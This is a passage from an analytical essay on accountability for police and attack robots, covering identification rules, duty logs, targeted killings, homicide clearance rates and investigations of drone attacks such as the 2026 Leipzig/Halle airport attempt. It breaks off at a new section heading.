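New York passed similar measures in May 2026, and a federal judge blocked them in August. According to KSL's *Judge rules New York can't ban federal agents from wearing face coverings*, Judge Mae D'Agostino accepted that the state appeared "well-intentioned in its pursuit of transparent policing", but wrote that she had to decide whether the measures were constitutional. She thought the supremacy clause of the US Constitution, under which federal law overrides state law, probably stopped New York from regulating federal officers.

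These judges were deciding who may regulate federal agents. They did not find that agents have a right to be anonymous, and Congress could still require them to identify themselves. Its defence act for 2021 already requires soldiers and federal officers who respond to a civil disturbance to display their agency's name and either their own name or a unique identifier. The act exempts undercover officers and people who do not normally wear a uniform.

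If these rulings mean a state cannot make a federal agent wear a badge, it probably cannot make a federal agency put a number on a police robot either. A Californian injured by a federal robot would have to rely on Congress or the agency itself to have made it identifiable.

The case for identification is stronger for robots than for people. The government's main argument for masks is that someone might follow an agent home, but a robot has no family to threaten, and a number on its casing does not reveal where its operator lives. The number is also more necessary on a robot, because witnesses may remember a masked man's voice, height or limp, while machines of the same model look alike.

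However, the number identifies only the machine. A masked agent who hits someone is at least the person who did it, whereas a police robot may have a pilot, a supervisor who authorised force, and a commander who sent it out. To identify them, a complainant would need a duty record showing who was responsible for that machine at that minute. Without one, the police force could confirm that the robot was its own but be unable or unwilling to say who used it.

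When robots are autonomous, the responsibility gap adds to this difficulty, and Human Rights Watch doubts in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that victims could rely on suing the manufacturer instead. In the United States, a company that supplies the government can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers it knew about. A separate exception protects suppliers when the harm results from authorised combat. The exception for approved designs might cover a police robot at a demonstration, although the combat exception should not.

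Robots could also make it easier to hold officers to account. Heyns noted that programmers can make robots leave a digital trail, which may allow better scrutiny than is often possible with soldiers. On LessWrong, the commenter who raised soldiers' atrocities argued that an army could log a drone's orders and the main steps in its decisions, and keep the logs indefinitely. He would rather campaign for accountable drones than against autonomous ones. Such logs could be more reliable than testimony. After a police shooting, the officers present may have seen different things, forgotten some of what they saw, or agreed on a story. A good log would contain the time of the order, the account that issued it, and the video the operator acted on.

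One weakness of the log is that it may record a decision without explaining it. Human Rights Watch warns that an autonomous weapon could mistake a disabled person's cane for a gun. The log might record that the software classed the cane as a gun with 94 per cent confidence. Investigators might still be unable to find out why, because engineers cannot fully reconstruct how such software reaches its results. But investigators could establish who deployed the weapon near a crowd and what that person knew about its error rate.

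The more serious weakness is that the government holds the log. Officers who would lie for a colleague can also delete a file or say that the recorder failed. A robot's record is better evidence than human testimony only if someone outside the police can obtain it.

The same machines also make protesters easier to identify. Human Rights Watch reports widespread use of surveillance drones to record and profile demonstrators, including in France, Hong Kong and the Occupied Palestinian Territory. An unmarked police drone with a good camera lets the government identify protesters while they cannot identify anyone on the government's side. Many people will stay away from a protest if they expect the government to know they were there.

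### Killing critics and denying it

Suarez thought that governments would use robots to stop opposition movements early. Marketers already analyse people's data trails to find influential people, and a repressive government could use the same analysis to find a movement's organisers and kill them before their ideas spread. Suarez believed that borders would give exiles little protection from drones that nobody could trace.

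An established tyranny has little use for that kind of secrecy inside its own borders. It controls the police and prosecutors, so it can kill a critic with an ordinary gun and order them not to investigate. Many tyrannies kill openly because they want people to be afraid. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence could keep a tyrant in power with little or no violence, much as fear of the police and army often does now. That threat works only if people know who controls the machines, so a government that denied owning them would weaken it.

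Deniability is more useful to a government that could still lose an election, a case in an independent court or foreign aid. Such a government might want its opponents to suspect that it was behind a robot attack, but not want judges and donors to be able to prove it. It might be able to admit that the robot was its own but claim that somebody else had hacked it, which Heyns lists among the dangers of lethal robots. Without a trustworthy log, this claim would be hard to refute.

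The argument that robots make killings deniable is strongest for killings abroad, where the ruler does not control the investigation. In August 2019 a Russian gunman shot a Chechen exile in a Berlin park. Witnesses saw him throw his gun into the river, and police arrested him nearby. In 2021 a German court sentenced him to life in prison and found that Russian state agencies had ordered the murder. If a drone had fired the shots, police would have had no prisoner to identify, and prosecutors might have had no trial in which to present their evidence against Russia. They would still have known who the victim's enemy was, which is also why suspicion quickly fell on Israel after the machine-gun killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.

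Heyns expected autonomous robots to appeal to states that carry out targeted killings, because they could make precise strikes anywhere in the world, even without a communication link. He worried mainly about law and sovereignty, arguing that states that treat the whole world as a battlefield use force where there is no armed conflict and the stricter rules of human rights law apply. That danger remains even when states act openly. The United States publicly defended drone strikes outside recognised battlefields for years, so a government may acknowledge a killing programme and still face few consequences.

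A government that uses a robot to kill abroad does not have to send an agent whom the host country might capture, interrogate and put on trial. But governments could already limit that risk by using poison or hired criminals, and a robot leaves physical evidence of its own. Robots make such killings easier to deny, but governments probably benefit more from robots' obedience.

### Numbers, logs and limits on weapons

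The simplest remedy for anonymous state force is to put a large, unique number on every police robot, as many police forces do for uniformed officers. The number must link to a record of who operated the machine and who authorised any use of force. Heyns suggested that states might have to assign responsibility before they use a lethal robot, so that nobody could dispute it afterwards. That would help with the responsibility gap as well as anonymity, because the named person would know in advance that they would have to answer for the result.

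He also suggested that states fit recording devices and review all the footage whenever a robot kills, whatever the victim's status. Without the last condition, a government could avoid a review by calling the victim a terrorist. But a review by the agency that did the killing would not be worth much, so an independent complaints body or a court should hold its own copy of the log, which the robot would send while operating or soon afterwards. To keep a covert operation secret, the police could encrypt that copy and allow the independent body to open it only after a complaint or a death, but they could not edit it undetected.

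Other proposals would limit the weapons themselves. Police robots can already kill. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas shot dead five police officers, and the police killed him with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The police chief announced and defended the killing, so nobody had to trace the robot. In November 2022 San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed its decision a week later after a public outcry. The board could decide this because a 2021 state law requires Californian police to get their local governing body's approval to use military equipment.

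Companies have sold armed machines for police work for years. The University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* describes a later report to the UN General Assembly, in which Heyns gave examples of systems that police and private security firms could buy to control demonstrations, guard strategic buildings and hunt down escapees. He argued that an armed drone can hardly do a police officer's job, which includes using as little force as possible and helping people in need. In 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the UN's investigator on freedom of assembly, called for a ban at assemblies on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. They said police should use remote-controlled force there only with the greatest caution, and that an officer should stay personally in control of releasing it.

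The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, concluded in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. The committee cannot enforce this. Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and require meaningful human control over the rest, in policing as well as war. It counts at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, but only to hold further consultations.

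All these remedies depend on a government that obeys its own laws, and a tyrant can remove the numbers and switch off the logs. They are most useful while courts and newspapers can still respond. If every police robot normally carries a number, people will notice machines without one, and an independent body that receives the logs can raise the alarm when they stop arriving.

### State machines that need no identification

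Existing identification rules do little to help because they mostly cover private drones and exempt many government ones. The European Union's 2018 basic aviation regulation does not apply to aircraft doing military, customs, police, border control, coastguard, firefighting or search and rescue work for a public authority. The duties to register a drone and broadcast its identity are based on that regulation, so they do not bind a police drone over a demonstration unless the member state has chosen to apply them.

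The American exemptions are narrower. The federal Remote ID rule, published in 2021, applies only to drones that must be registered, which excludes aircraft of the US armed forces. Manufacturers also do not have to build the broadcast into drones made for the federal government. State and local police must register their drones and broadcast, unless the FAA authorises them not to. Both the European and the American rules come from aviation law, so neither covers a police robot that walks or drives.

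| Machine | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military drone | Exempt | Exempt |
| Police drone | Exempt, unless the member state opts in | State and local police must broadcast, unless the FAA authorises otherwise |
| Ground robot | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A drone that broadcasts its position would warn a kidnapper that police were overhead, and would show an enemy where to aim. But these reasons apply only while the machine is working, so they do not explain why a government should keep no record that an independent body could consult the following week.

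The exemptions also make impostors harder to recognise. Where police may lawfully fly drones without a broadcast, people at a protest cannot tell whether such a drone overhead belongs to the police, a foreign intelligence service or a private individual with a grudge. Anyone who wants to pass as the police can buy the same model and turn off the broadcast.

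## The case that people who use robots will still be caught

Some critics of the forecasts made by Wittes, Blum and Suarez say that few people would send a robot to hurt someone even if they could get away with it. Others say that they would be caught, because even if nobody sees the person using the robot, investigators can still find evidence of that person's quarrel with the victim, purchases and preparations.

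### Two reviews of *The Future of Violence*

In *The New America*, a review for The New York Review of Books, the lawyer David Cole (2015) mocked the spider drone, writing that he was not holding his breath for "this futuristic variation on Psycho". In the version he describes, the drone takes a DNA sample from the victim and checks it against a worldwide database before killing. The database is a bigger problem for the scenario than Cole noticed, because if everyone's DNA were on file, a few skin cells on the spider could identify whoever had handled it.

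Cole nevertheless accepted the book's basic point, that new technology also empowers individuals who might do harm. He objected that Wittes and Blum too quickly lost sight of the danger from government surveillance. His review describes how much evidence ordinary life now creates. The GPS in a phone or car, for example, can show where it was at any time to within 16 to 27 feet. Such records are a major reason to expect that police will find people who use robots, so the sceptics' case relies on the surveillance that Cole wanted to limit.

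Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was harsher in his 2015 review of Wittes and Blum. He began with a headline from that year's Memorial Day, "Drone Hits 2 People during Parade". The owner had lost control of a small drone, which hit a building and fell on two spectators. One had a nicked neck and declined treatment, and the police described the owner as very apologetic. Harper argued that most people are nice and have good reasons to stay nice, and that where those reasons fail, the law makes harming others less attractive. He added that defences soon follow new dangers. The only plausible exception, he thought, was an engineered disease, which might do extraordinary damage before any defence could work.

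Harper is right that the ability to do harm does not automatically lead to harm. But Wittes and Blum claimed only that some people would misuse these technologies, and even a few could do serious harm. If each year one American in a million used a robot to commit a murder they would not otherwise have risked, there would be about 340 more murders annually. Harper also relies on the law to deter people, but it does so only if they expect to be caught, and whether they would is in dispute.

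### Motive, and how many killers already escape

Police usually start with the people around the victim, and those people are the same whether or not the killer used a robot. A life insurance policy, an affair or a history of threats can point to a man who killed his wife with a drone just as it can to one who used a knife. The killer may also have told a friend what he was planning.

The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) gives the relationship between victim and killer for most American homicides, including negligent and justifiable ones:

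| Killer's relationship to the victim | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Family member | 2,295 | 16.7% |
| Known to the victim, not family | 4,822 | 35.1% |
| Stranger | 2,454 | 17.9% |
| Mostly unknown | 4,163 | 30.3% |

At least half of these victims knew their killer. Strangers probably killed more than the 18 per cent shown, because police often cannot establish the relationship until they have identified a suspect. If every unknown case involved a stranger, the strangers' share would be 48 per cent.

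Many killers already escape. American police "clear" a murder when they arrest someone for it, or when they know who did it but cannot make an arrest, for example because the killer is dead. The crime analyst Jeff Asher, in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, puts the clearance rate for 2025 at 66.5 per cent, up from around 50 per cent in 2021 and 2022. At the FBI's estimated murder rate of 4.1 per 100,000 people, that leaves roughly 4,700 murders uncleared, even in a good year. Some of the people arrested will also be acquitted. It is therefore too strong to claim that killers will be caught, whatever weapon they use. Sceptics can reasonably claim only that robots will not add much to the number who escape.

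Factors other than the weapon also affect the clearance rate. Germany solves more than 90 per cent of its homicides, according to NewsNation's *Nearly half of all US murders go unsolved, data shows*, although countries differ in how they count solved cases. Omaha, Nebraska, reached 90 per cent in 2019, and CSG Justice Center's *How State Policymakers Can Increase Violent Crime Solve Rates* presents the city as a model of cooperation between police and residents. Asher attributes much of the recent US improvement to a fall in murders.

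His other explanation is that the share of murders committed with guns fell from over 76 per cent to about 72 per cent, and gun murders tend to be harder to solve. This supports the forecasters. Many shootings involve gangs and frightened witnesses, but gun murders may also be harder to solve partly because a gunman need not touch the victim, and a killer who uses a drone is further away still.

Police can also identify a suspect from motive and still lack the evidence to convict. Suppose four people wanted a man dead. If someone stabbed him at nine in the evening, three of them might prove they were elsewhere, and detectives could concentrate on the fourth. If a drone on a programmed route killed him, an alibi for nine o'clock would not rule anyone out. Police might suspect the right person in both cases but have enough evidence for a trial only in the first. In the drone case, the three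 innocent people would also remain under suspicion.

### Evidence from before the launch

To separate those four suspects, police need traces of preparation. Somebody had to buy the machine or its parts, build or adapt it, test it, carry it to the launch point and launch it. Suppose that each of these five steps has a one in five chance of leaving evidence that identifies the attacker, and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one step does so is

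1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

An attacker careful enough to cut the chance at each step to one in twenty faces a much smaller risk:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

These figures are invented, and in reality the steps are not independent, because someone who is careful with one purchase will probably be careful with the rest. The argument is strong for people who act in anger but much weaker for those who plan patiently.

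Purchase records may help police less than the sceptics hope. Pavlo Tsybenko, acting director of a military academy near Kyiv, described an attack drone that his academy made with Chinese microchips, parts from the shopping site AliExpress and batteries from Tesla cars, in an interview quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Future of Drone Warfare* (2023). The drone costs up to $400 and carries up to 2.5 kilograms of explosives. DSHR's Blog (2024) estimates that the war in Ukraine has made precision strikes 10 to 100 times cheaper, which brings them within reach of individuals. Hobbyists buy many of the same parts, so a record of buying them proves little by itself.

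However, Tsybenko's list does not include the explosive. An army can supply its own, but a private killer has to steal it, buy it illegally or make it, and each of these is a crime that police may discover before the attack. Testing it is also noisy. A stalker who only wants to film his victim needs no explosive, so the argument from preparation is stronger for murder than for harassment.

### Rifles, poison and parcel bombs

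Killers have long had ways to avoid being seen. In a LessWrong discussion of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, one participant was somewhat reassured that trucks and rifles have been available for decades and that we know roughly how often terrorists use them. A drone adds little to the threat if an older weapon is just as deadly and just as anonymous.

Police have a mixed record against older methods of killing anonymously. In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, in shops around Chicago. Seven people died, and prosecutors have never charged anyone with their murders. In October 2002 two men hidden in a car shot and killed ten strangers in and around Washington, DC. Witnesses saw almost nothing useful. Police identified the pair after a caller claiming to be the sniper mentioned an earlier shooting in Alabama, where one of the two men had left a fingerprint.

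Someone who hires a killer can stay far from the crime, but the killer becomes a potential witness and may turn out to be an undercover officer. A robot cannot testify against its user as part of a plea bargain, which is a real advantage for someone who would otherwise have to hire help.

The closest precedent for a robot is the parcel bomb, which also reaches the victim while the sender is elsewhere. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", posted or planted sixteen bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. He built them from scrap so that investigators could not trace the parts to a shop. The FBI found him in 1996 only because his brother recognised his ideas and style in a manifesto that newspapers had published at Kaczynski's demand.

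Private killers have been able to use parcel bombs for generations, yet few have, which supports the sceptics because it suggests that most murderers do not choose the method that is hardest to trace. But Kaczynski went uncaught for 17 years, and both he and the Washington snipers helped the police by communicating. Someone who killed for private reasons and kept quiet would have been harder to find. A drone may also tempt people who would never post a bomb, since it has a camera, can be called back, and takes little skill to fly.

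### Whether defences will keep up

Harper's expectation that defences will follow dangers was central to a dispute about the short film *Slaughterbots*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released the film in November 2017. In it, unknown attackers murder politicians and student activists with palm-sized drones that recognise people's faces and kill with small explosive charges.

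Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, replied in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four of the film's assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

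Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 that autonomous weapons could still plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can kill more people simply by launching more machines. They said history contradicted Scharre's view that a ban would not work, and called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but differed over how institutions would react. Scharre expected armed groups to launch more drone attacks, with more autonomy, but not on the scale of mass destruction.

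The two sides hardly disagree about a single murder. Scharre conceded that nothing could keep the technology for crude autonomous weapons away from would-be terrorists. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that no spy agency could find everyone making small numbers of drones, and he wanted a treaty mainly to prevent mass production. If neither a treaty nor export controls can stop a man from building one drone in his garage, the intended victim has to rely on physical defences and on the builder's fear of being traced.

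Physical defences mostly protect important places. Chicken wire over a window does not protect someone walking to a car. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes DroneHunter, an interceptor that, once a person has authorised the chase, follows a hostile drone by radar, nets it and lowers it to the ground by parachute. Capturing the drone this way should also leave investigators with a nearly intact machine, but a city is unlikely to provide an interceptor for every street. Tsybenko expected Europeans to need nets above their cities, or at least above government buildings.

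Weaver, the computer security researcher, argues that governments must pay for research into civilian defences now, because police cannot keep secret military systems in the back of their cars. If he is right, defences do not follow dangers as reliably as Harper assumed. Manufacturers did quickly introduce tamper-evident packaging after the Tylenol murders, but a seal on a bottle is cheap and does not record anyone's movements.

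Investigators may adapt faster than defenders. A reader commenting on Asher's article reported a conversation with Baltimore's chief of criminal investigations, who credited a large rise in solved cases partly to better use of cameras, number-plate readers, phone data and AI. All of these could help investigators find someone who drove to a launch point with a drone.

### Strangers, public figures and orders from abroad

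In December 2024 a gunman shot and killed Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a street in Manhattan. Millions of people had dealt with the company, so a grudge against it did little to narrow the search. Police released camera pictures of a man's face, and five days later they arrested a suspect after people in a Pennsylvania restaurant recognised him. If the killer had used a drone, police might have had no picture of his face to release.

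A long list of enemies also makes purchase records less useful. Suppose that one adult in 200 has bought parts suitable for an attack drone. Among ten people with a motive to kill a shopkeeper, police would expect

10 / 200 = 0.05

innocent buyers, so anyone on the list who had bought the parts would stand out. Among 100,000 people who hate a politician, they would expect

100,000 / 200 = 500.

Police would need several more clues, such as a phone near the launch point, to narrow the suspects to a handful. They put far more effort into killings of prominent people than into ordinary murders, which makes up for some of the difficulty. But a random attack on an unknown person may offer neither a motive to follow nor a large team of detectives.

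Police may identify someone who orders an attack from abroad and still be unable to arrest him. If he hired a local person to launch the drone, they may catch that person, who may know only an online name and the payment amount. The sceptics can be right that investigators will find someone, even if the person most to blame remains free.

### What would prove the sceptics wrong

The best test would compare murders by robot with murders by gun when the victims are similar, for example estranged wives with estranged wives. Police should have a couple of years to work on each case before anyone counts it as unsolved. If they normally clear two murders in three, the chance that they would clear no more than two of the first ten private robot murders is

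(1 + 20 + 180) / 3¹⁰ = 201 / 59,049 ≈ 0.3 per cent.

So even ten cases could seriously weaken the sceptics' position. It would also count against them if police regularly named a suspect with an obvious motive but prosecutors could not connect that person to the machine.

If murders rose because people wrongly believed that robots made them untraceable, a normal clearance rate would not settle the matter. The comparison would also leave out deaths that nobody recognises as murder, such as those caused by Blum's spider with its undetectable poison.

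## How investigations of drone attacks have ended

Several attacks and suspected attacks since 2018 provide a test of both the forecasts and the sceptics' reply. The most informative is the failed attack at Leipzig/Halle airport in August 2026. Within a month, German investigators had found DNA, identified two suspects and gathered enough evidence for their government to blame Russia. Three months after the attack, they were still looking for another person and had announced no arrests.

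### The drone beside the cargo plane

Leipzig/Halle is a major freight airport in eastern Germany. Ukrainian Antonov cargo planes use it regularly, and so do flights carrying equipment to NATO troops, according to AP's *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026). Shortly before midnight on 4 August, somebody saw an unknown object flying near the airport. Several aircraft diverted to other airports, and an object was found near the southern runway (Polizeidirektion Leipzig's *Sichtung eines unbekannten Objektes am Flughafen* (2026)). This was a drone carrying explosives and a detonator, and it lay close to the Antonovs.

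A bus driver, not a sensor, found the Leipzig airport drone. Großwald's *Germany's Federal Prosecutor General Takes the Leipzig Drone Case* adds that the airport was still waiting for detection equipment that the federal government had already funded. Specialists examined the drone with a robot and removed the detonator, and police later carried out a controlled explosion, according to the aviation magazine Airways. Tests pointed to the military explosives Semtex and PETN (Népszava's *GRU-ügynökig vezet a lipcsei repülőtér elleni robbanódrónos merénylet ügyének nyomozása* (2026)). Investigators think the drone would have exploded beside the aircraft if the detonator had worked.

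Investigators began by looking for people. On 5 August, Saxony's state criminal police (LKA Sachsen, 2026) asked anyone who had been near the airport since the previous afternoon to report people, vehicles and anything relevant on social media. Federal prosecutors had taken over the case by 7 August because they thought the attack could affect Germany's security, according to ntv's *Generalbundesanwalt sieht in Drohnen-Vorfall "schwerwiegenden Angriff"* (2026).

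Investigators found more equipment over the following weeks, and Euronews published *Third drone and suspected explosives found at German airport* (2026) on 25 August, three weeks after the attack. Accounts of the other two drones differ. Burke and Ford (2026), in *Germany blames Russia for attempted airport drone attack*, write that one may have collided with a DHL aircraft, but two were destroyed during take-off, according to reports of investigative files leaked to the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*. Experts at the federal criminal police office (BKA) thought the attackers might have used more than three drones.

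The best evidence was biological, despite the claim in 2010 that robots leave no DNA. The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026), drawing on three German news organisations, reports that investigators found DNA inside a tin that held explosives and on an antenna fixed to a tree near the airport. Database records in Lithuania and Finland matched the DNA to a man born in Belarus, whom Finnish police had suspected of theft. He had entered Germany on an Italian tourist visa, which investigators believe the Italian consulate in Minsk issued in late April. They also suspect him of burning down a hardware shop in Łódź, Poland, in 2024. Zoria's *A Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal* (2026) adds that he left a scrap of glove on the control equipment.

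The other suspect apparently organised the attack and trained the people who carried it out. He flew into Berlin from Turkey in late July, hired a car and drove towards Leipzig. Two days before the attack, he flew from the same airport to Serbia. This gave him the same sort of alibi as Gabriella Blum's imaginary killer in Provence, but investigators identified him anyway. According to The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026), German security agencies believe he is an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They already knew of his possible GRU links when he landed in Berlin but did not put him under surveillance.

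Early reports disagree about the two men's nationalities. One describes the organiser as a Russian-born man with a Latvian passport and the other suspect as a Belarusian-born man with a Russian one, while another calls them Russian and Belarusian. Police could match the second man's DNA in the databases only because he already had a police record. An intelligence service that hires petty criminals is likely to get people whose DNA is on file, so the same method may not identify a private attacker who has never been arrested.

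### How Germany came to blame Russia

On 1 September, four weeks after the attack, Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt and Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul announced that Russia was responsible. They said the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonator were familiar from other Russian operations and from the war in Ukraine. Dobrindt also cited intelligence that the people involved had acted for Russian state bodies. He thought that the device required advanced technical expertise but that "low-level" agents had carried out the plan. He did not say which Russian agency was behind the attack.

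Germany announced that it would close the Russian consulate in Bonn by 18 September and end the contract that allowed the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin, to operate. It also tightened entry checks on Russians and proposed more names for European Union sanctions. Russia withdrew its consent for the German consulate in St Petersburg and shut the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, throughout the country.

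Vladimir Putin denied the accusations. Burke and Ford quote him asking where the proof was and then saying that it "has been planted". He also accused the German government of falsifying evidence to distract voters from its problems (Höller, 2026, *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*). Russia's ambassador called the incident a "hastily concocted provocation".

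The evidence for Russian involvement is strong, but most people have to take it on trust because the government withheld its concrete evidence to protect the investigation (RTL's *Drohnenanschlagsversuch auf Leipziger Flughafen* (2026)). Familiar components alone are weak evidence, because thousands of Russian drones have come down in Ukraine and other people could copy them or reuse their parts. The DNA identifies someone who handled the tin and the antenna, but not whoever paid him. The organiser is the best link to the Russian state if he is a GRU officer, but the public evidence for that comes from leaked files. Russia also had an obvious motive, since the planes carried supplies to its enemy. If Putin is right, somebody framed Russia using a man whom German agencies already associated with the GRU and who is now probably in Russia.

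That may be enough for a government, but a criminal court would need more. Népszava reports that investigators now have to prove what instructions each person received from the suspected Russian sponsors. They also want to know how the parts and explosives reached Germany and who supplied vehicles, accommodation and local knowledge. Chancellor Friedrich Merz told parliament on 9 September that the preparations had taken months in Russia, where German police cannot search offices or question witnesses.

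In the latest update, on 6 November, *Personenfahndung nach Drohnenangriff auf Leipzig/Halle* (2026) reported that the BKA had identified two suspects and was asking the public about a third person, who had ridden an e-bike in the area between 31 July and 4 August. Witnesses might remember this person, who wore a thick jacket, gloves and a hood in midsummer. The BKA apparently did not know the person's name, so it published an AI-generated picture. By then investigators had also found a probable launch site on a path between two villages and more suspected equipment near an industrial estate. They have probably recovered more evidence from this attack than police could hope for in most private crimes.

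The case may still end without a trial. The Insider reported that the investigators doubted the suspects would be brought to justice, because Germany had failed to detain Russian agents in earlier cases when they stayed out of Europe. They cited the 2015 hack of the German parliament as an example.

### The same airport two years earlier

In July 2024 a parcel containing an incendiary device caught fire at a logistics centre at Leipzig/Halle before it could be loaded onto a plane. Western officials suspect Russian intelligence of organising that attack too. The parcel had been posted in Vilnius, where a trial was still running in August 2026, according to Großwald. The newspaper *Bild* reported that DNA from the drone investigation matched DNA from the 2024 fire, but did not say whose it was.

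A parcel and a drone both let the sender stay away from the target. The parcel investigation has gone further so far, in that prosecutors have brought people to court, but they have also had two more years to work on it.

Attackers who come in person can also escape. When Germany blamed Russia for the drones, police were still looking for the people who had sabotaged two Berlin power stations in September 2025 and January 2026 (Il Foglio's *Germany accuses Moscow of the attack in Leipzig* (2026)). Without such comparisons, it is easy to blame the use of drones for investigative failures that are common in sabotage cases generally.

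### Attacks on a scientist and two leaders

The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the Iranian nuclear scientist, on 27 November 2020 is the best-documented killing of a chosen victim by a remotely operated machine. Some early Iranian accounts described a gun battle with several attackers. Within days, officials said that no attackers had been at the scene and that the killers had used electronic equipment. In 2021 Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi of the *New York Times* reported that the weapon was a machine gun on a robotic mount in a parked pickup truck. A gunner more than 1,000 miles away fired it over a satellite link. Software adjusted his aim to compensate for a 1.6-second delay and the truck's shaking.

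The truck was supposed to blow up and destroy the gun, but most of the gun survived, so Iranian investigators could examine it. Iran blamed Israel almost at once. Israel has not formally admitted the killing, although Yossi Cohen, a former head of its intelligence agency Mossad, came close to doing so in a television interview in 2021.

The only people known to have been punished were three minor figures, whom Iran executed in June 2025 for smuggling in equipment that its judiciary had connected with the killing. Human rights organisations condemned their trials as unfair, so the executions are poor evidence that Iran found the right people. Iran has never been able to arrest the gunner or the officials who gave the order.

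In Caracas on 4 August 2018, two drones carrying explosives flew towards a military parade where President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. One exploded in the air and the other hit a block of flats. Seven soldiers were injured. Both were large commercial drones of a kind that film crews use, steered by people with remote controls. The Venezuelan government announced six arrests the next day and soon accused an opposition legislator, Juan Requesens, and several others. In August 2022 a court convicted 17 people, sentencing Requesens to eight years in prison and others to up to 30.

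The Caracas investigation produced the most convictions of any described here. But Maduro's government controlled the courts and had already wanted to imprison some of the opponents who were convicted. It broadcast a confession by Requesens that his family and colleagues said he had made under duress. The plot was probably real, since a man who claimed to be one of the organisers later showed CNN videos of the drones being tested in Colombia. Some of those convicted may have taken part, but the number of convictions does not measure how well Venezuela can trace a drone.

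On 7 November 2021 an explosive drone hit the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, and injured several of his guards. Iraqi forces shot down two other drones. Nobody claimed the attack. Iraqi officials told reporters that Iran-backed militias, which had been disputing the results of a recent election, were responsible. Al-Kadhimi said that his government knew the attackers well and would expose them. He left office in October 2022 without publicly naming them.

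Iraq's investigators may have known more than they published. The suspected militias had seats in parliament, salaries from the state and thousands of armed men, and arresting their members could have started a war in the capital. Tracing the machine hardly matters in such a case, because the sponsor's power would protect it even if it were identified.

### Drones whose operators nobody found

In July 2020 a small DJI drone crashed on a roof beside an electricity substation in Hershey, Pennsylvania. Copper wire hung from it on two ropes, apparently to cause a short circuit. In a bulletin the following year, American security agencies called this the first known case of someone modifying a drone to attack the country's energy supply. The operator had tried to hide who owned the drone, and the agencies had not identified anyone.

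This case is the strongest support for the forecasters. Federal agencies took it seriously and had a largely intact drone, a common model from the largest manufacturer, but they identified only the model. However, nobody was hurt and the power stayed on, so the investigation was probably much smaller than it would have been after a death. There was also no individual victim whose enemies police could question, which is the main way the sceptics expect police to find suspects.

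In December 2018, repeated drone sightings at Gatwick airport, south of London, caused about 1,000 flights to be cancelled or diverted, affecting some 140,000 passengers. Police arrested an innocent local couple, held them for 36 hours and released them without charge. The man flew model aircraft, but his employer said he had been at work during the sightings. Newspapers published the couple's names, and in 2020 the police paid them about £200,000 in damages and legal costs.

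Sussex Police closed the Gatwick investigation in September 2019. They counted 129 separate drone sightings, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible, such as pilots and airport staff. They had recovered no drone connected with the disruption, and no photograph clearly showed one. During the incident, a senior detective had said there might never have been a drone. The police later insisted there had been one, but they had no machine to trace to anyone.

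The European sightings of 2025 produced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Copenhagen airport closed for several hours on the night of 22 September, and Munich restricted flights in early October. Fakti's *Military drones spotted over Munich airport* (2025) cites *Bild*'s claim that the Munich drones were military reconnaissance models. A police helicopter searched for the operator and found nobody. Germany recorded more than 1,000 suspicious flights that year, according to DW's *Germany registers over 1,000 suspicious drone flights* (2025). Merz said his government believed Russia was behind many of them. Holger Münch, the head of the BKA, also suspected a state but said nobody could be completely certain that Russia was steering them all.

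French forces boarded an oil tanker that had been off Denmark around the time of the drone sightings there. Prosecutors charged its captain with refusing to obey orders from the navy, an offence that can be proved without evidence that anyone launched a drone from the ship.

A similar incident took place at Leipzig/Halle on 11 October 2023, when unknown people repeatedly flew a drone over the airport's security area between 19:15 and 23:57. The whole airport stopped flights for at least eleven minutes (Polizeidirektion Leipzig's *Flugbetrieb vorübergehend eingestellt* (2023)). A woman who worked for a logistics company had reported the drone. The police named no suspect in their statement, and the incident received far less attention than the one in 2026.

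### Gangs, and plots that police stop early

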